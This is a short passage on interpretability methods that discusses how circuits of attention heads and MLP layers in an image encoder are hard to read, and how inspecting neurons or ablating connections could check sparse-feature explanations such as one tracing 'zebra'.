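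The largest drawback of a circuit of real components is that it is harder to read. A connection from a head in layer 5 to the MLP in layer 8 shows that information passed between them, but not whether it concerned stripes, legs or grass. Żukowska and colleagues propose examining the neurons within each connection to find out. Sparse features could also be used for this, and the circuit could then be used to check them. If removing a connection did not change the encoder's answer, a feature graph that traced "zebra" through that connection would probably be describing a step the encoder does not need.
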